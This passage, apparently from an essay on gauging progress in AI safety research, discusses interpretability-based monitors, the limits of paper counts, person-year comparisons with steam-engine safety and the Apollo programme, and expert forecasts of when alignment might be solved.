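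On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey set out the new priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The team planned to concentrate on safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. This is one team's judgement, partly about its own methods, but few groups have more experience of the problem.

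No count of papers would have revealed either fact. The total rose before, during and after the setbacks. Counts by narrower topic might have shown researchers moving from one technique to another, but only afterwards and without the reason. Citation counts would have been no better, because critics of a method cite it too.

An analyst could have found the first fact by collecting every experiment that compared the maps with a simpler method on the same task. The maps repeatedly failed to beat the simpler method, and the analyst could probably have seen this well before the field's output reflected it. The second fact would have been harder to find, because a company may never publish its tests of whether a tool works well enough to monitor its models. The analyst would have needed to ask the people running the tool. Nanda's team has made this kind of evidence easier to collect by judging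 its own work on practical tasks with measurable results.

### Estimating the distance to a solution

Some researchers have tried to estimate how much AI safety work remains, for example by comparing it with earlier technical problems. Chris Olah of Anthropic has drawn a scale of how difficult AI safety might be, from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, to impossible. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

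A 2026 comparison, made largely with language models, put numbers on part of this scale. It estimated that people had so far spent between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years on AI safety. Dividing this by the effort the earlier problems took gives the share of the work that would now be complete if AI safety turned out to be equally hard:

| Problem | Total person-years | Share complete, low estimate | Share complete, high estimate |
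|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | 12–24% | 90–180% |
| Apollo and earlier rocketry | 3.3–3.7 million | 0.1% | 0.7–0.8% |

The answer ranges from a thousandth of the work needed to nearly twice as much, depending mostly on the comparison chosen. The effort so far is also uncertain. One language model's estimate was 5,300 to 8,700 person-years, and another's was 12,000 to 26,000. For some problems, the effort spent is also a poor guide to how close a solution is. Mathematicians have spent an estimated 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P versus NP, less than engineers spent on steam-engine safety, and the problem is still unsolved. If AI safety needs a new idea, more ordinary research may not bring a solution much closer. Person-years are also becoming harder to interpret as AI systems take over more of the research.

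A second approach is to ask researchers when they expect alignment to be solved and compare their answers with forecasts of AGI. Fourteen people who met in London in 2022 to discuss AI safety tried this. The few willing to give a date all expected a solution by 2037. The group assumed a median of 2037 and a standard deviation of 10 years, then used public forecasts of an early form of AGI to calculate a 58.73 per cent chance that the solution would come first.

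Such a guess is far too uncertain to report to two decimal places. If the dates of a solution and of AGI are independent and normally distributed, a solution predicted for 2037 has about a 73 per cent chance of coming first under the Forecasting Research Institute's expert dates for AGI, assuming that AGI arrives. The chance is about 36 per cent under the dates from the 59 people surveyed in February 2026, whose median was 2033 with a 25 per cent chance by 2030. The two dates are also unlikely to be independent, because AI that speeds up research in general could bring both forward.

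The London group also proposed a definition of success. A panel of 15 recognised experts would estimate the probability that a proposed solution would make transformative AI improve human life, assuming nobody deliberately misused it. The solution would pass if their average estimate exceeded a threshold such as 75, 85 or 95 per cent. This gives a vague goal a definite test, but the test measures the panel's confidence. Experts who share a mistaken assumption could approve a solution that doesn't work, and whoever chose the panel could largely determine the verdict.

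Panels would be more informative if members also forecast the results of specific tests before anyone ran them. Suppose one member gives the lie detector a 90 per cent chance of passing on the next model, another gives it 30 per cent, and the detector fails. After 50 such questions, an analyst would have some idea whose judgement to trust about the remaining distance. However, forecasting tests of current models well wouldn't guarantee good judgement about systems far more capable than any yet built, which are the systems on which members' estimates of distance differ most.
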